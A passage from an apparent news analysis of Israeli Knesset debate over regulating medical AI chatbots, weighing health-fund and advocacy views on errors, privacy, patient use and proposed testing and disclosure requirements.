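Supporters of light regulation told the Knesset committee that Israel could lose more from delay than from mistakes. Lilach Tzuler, head of medical technologies at Clalit, said doctors were using Google long before ChatGPT and applying the critical judgement their training gives them. She asked for room to explore before heavy regulation. Asher Rochberger of Beit Issie Shapiro, an organisation for people with disabilities, said his wife has a syndrome that affects about 50 people in Israel. At least half the doctors the couple saw had never heard of it, and he thinks AI could help an average doctor treat such a patient.

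One argument for stricter rules is that AI makes errors. Neuman warned that it sometimes invents facts, and that gaps in its data could hurt minorities most. Yosef Press, the president of Lema'anchem, opposes a ban but doesn't want doctors to write discharge letters or recommendations based on AI alone. Arutz of Leumit agreed that the field needs regulation and said that many AI companies have loose privacy policies or even sell user data, but he too feared rules that would block progress.

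Tzuler's argument is sound for doctors but weaker when applied to patients, who lack the medical training it relies on. But strict rules would do little to limit patients' use either. If a ministry can't keep doctors in its own hospitals from using ChatGPT on their phones, it can't stop a woman from asking about her blood test at home. A ban would also take away explanations that are often correct.

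The state has more influence over what hospitals and health funds offer. It could require them to tell patients when they are talking to a machine, to test each service in Hebrew and Arabic with ordinary members before launch, and to record cases where the service gives dangerous advice. Meeting these requirements would cost money and might delay features such as Meuhedet's promised explanation of blood tests. During the delay, members would keep asking general chatbots that haven't been tested this way, so overly demanding rules could leave them worse off.

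On the December panel, Zeltser said that AI tools only advise the person treating the patient, at least for now. Balicer disagreed, and expects autonomous systems to talk to patients and give them recommendations within two or three years. Assuta's assistant depends on a doctor approving the result, but that requirement would not protect patients who get advice directly from an autonomous system.
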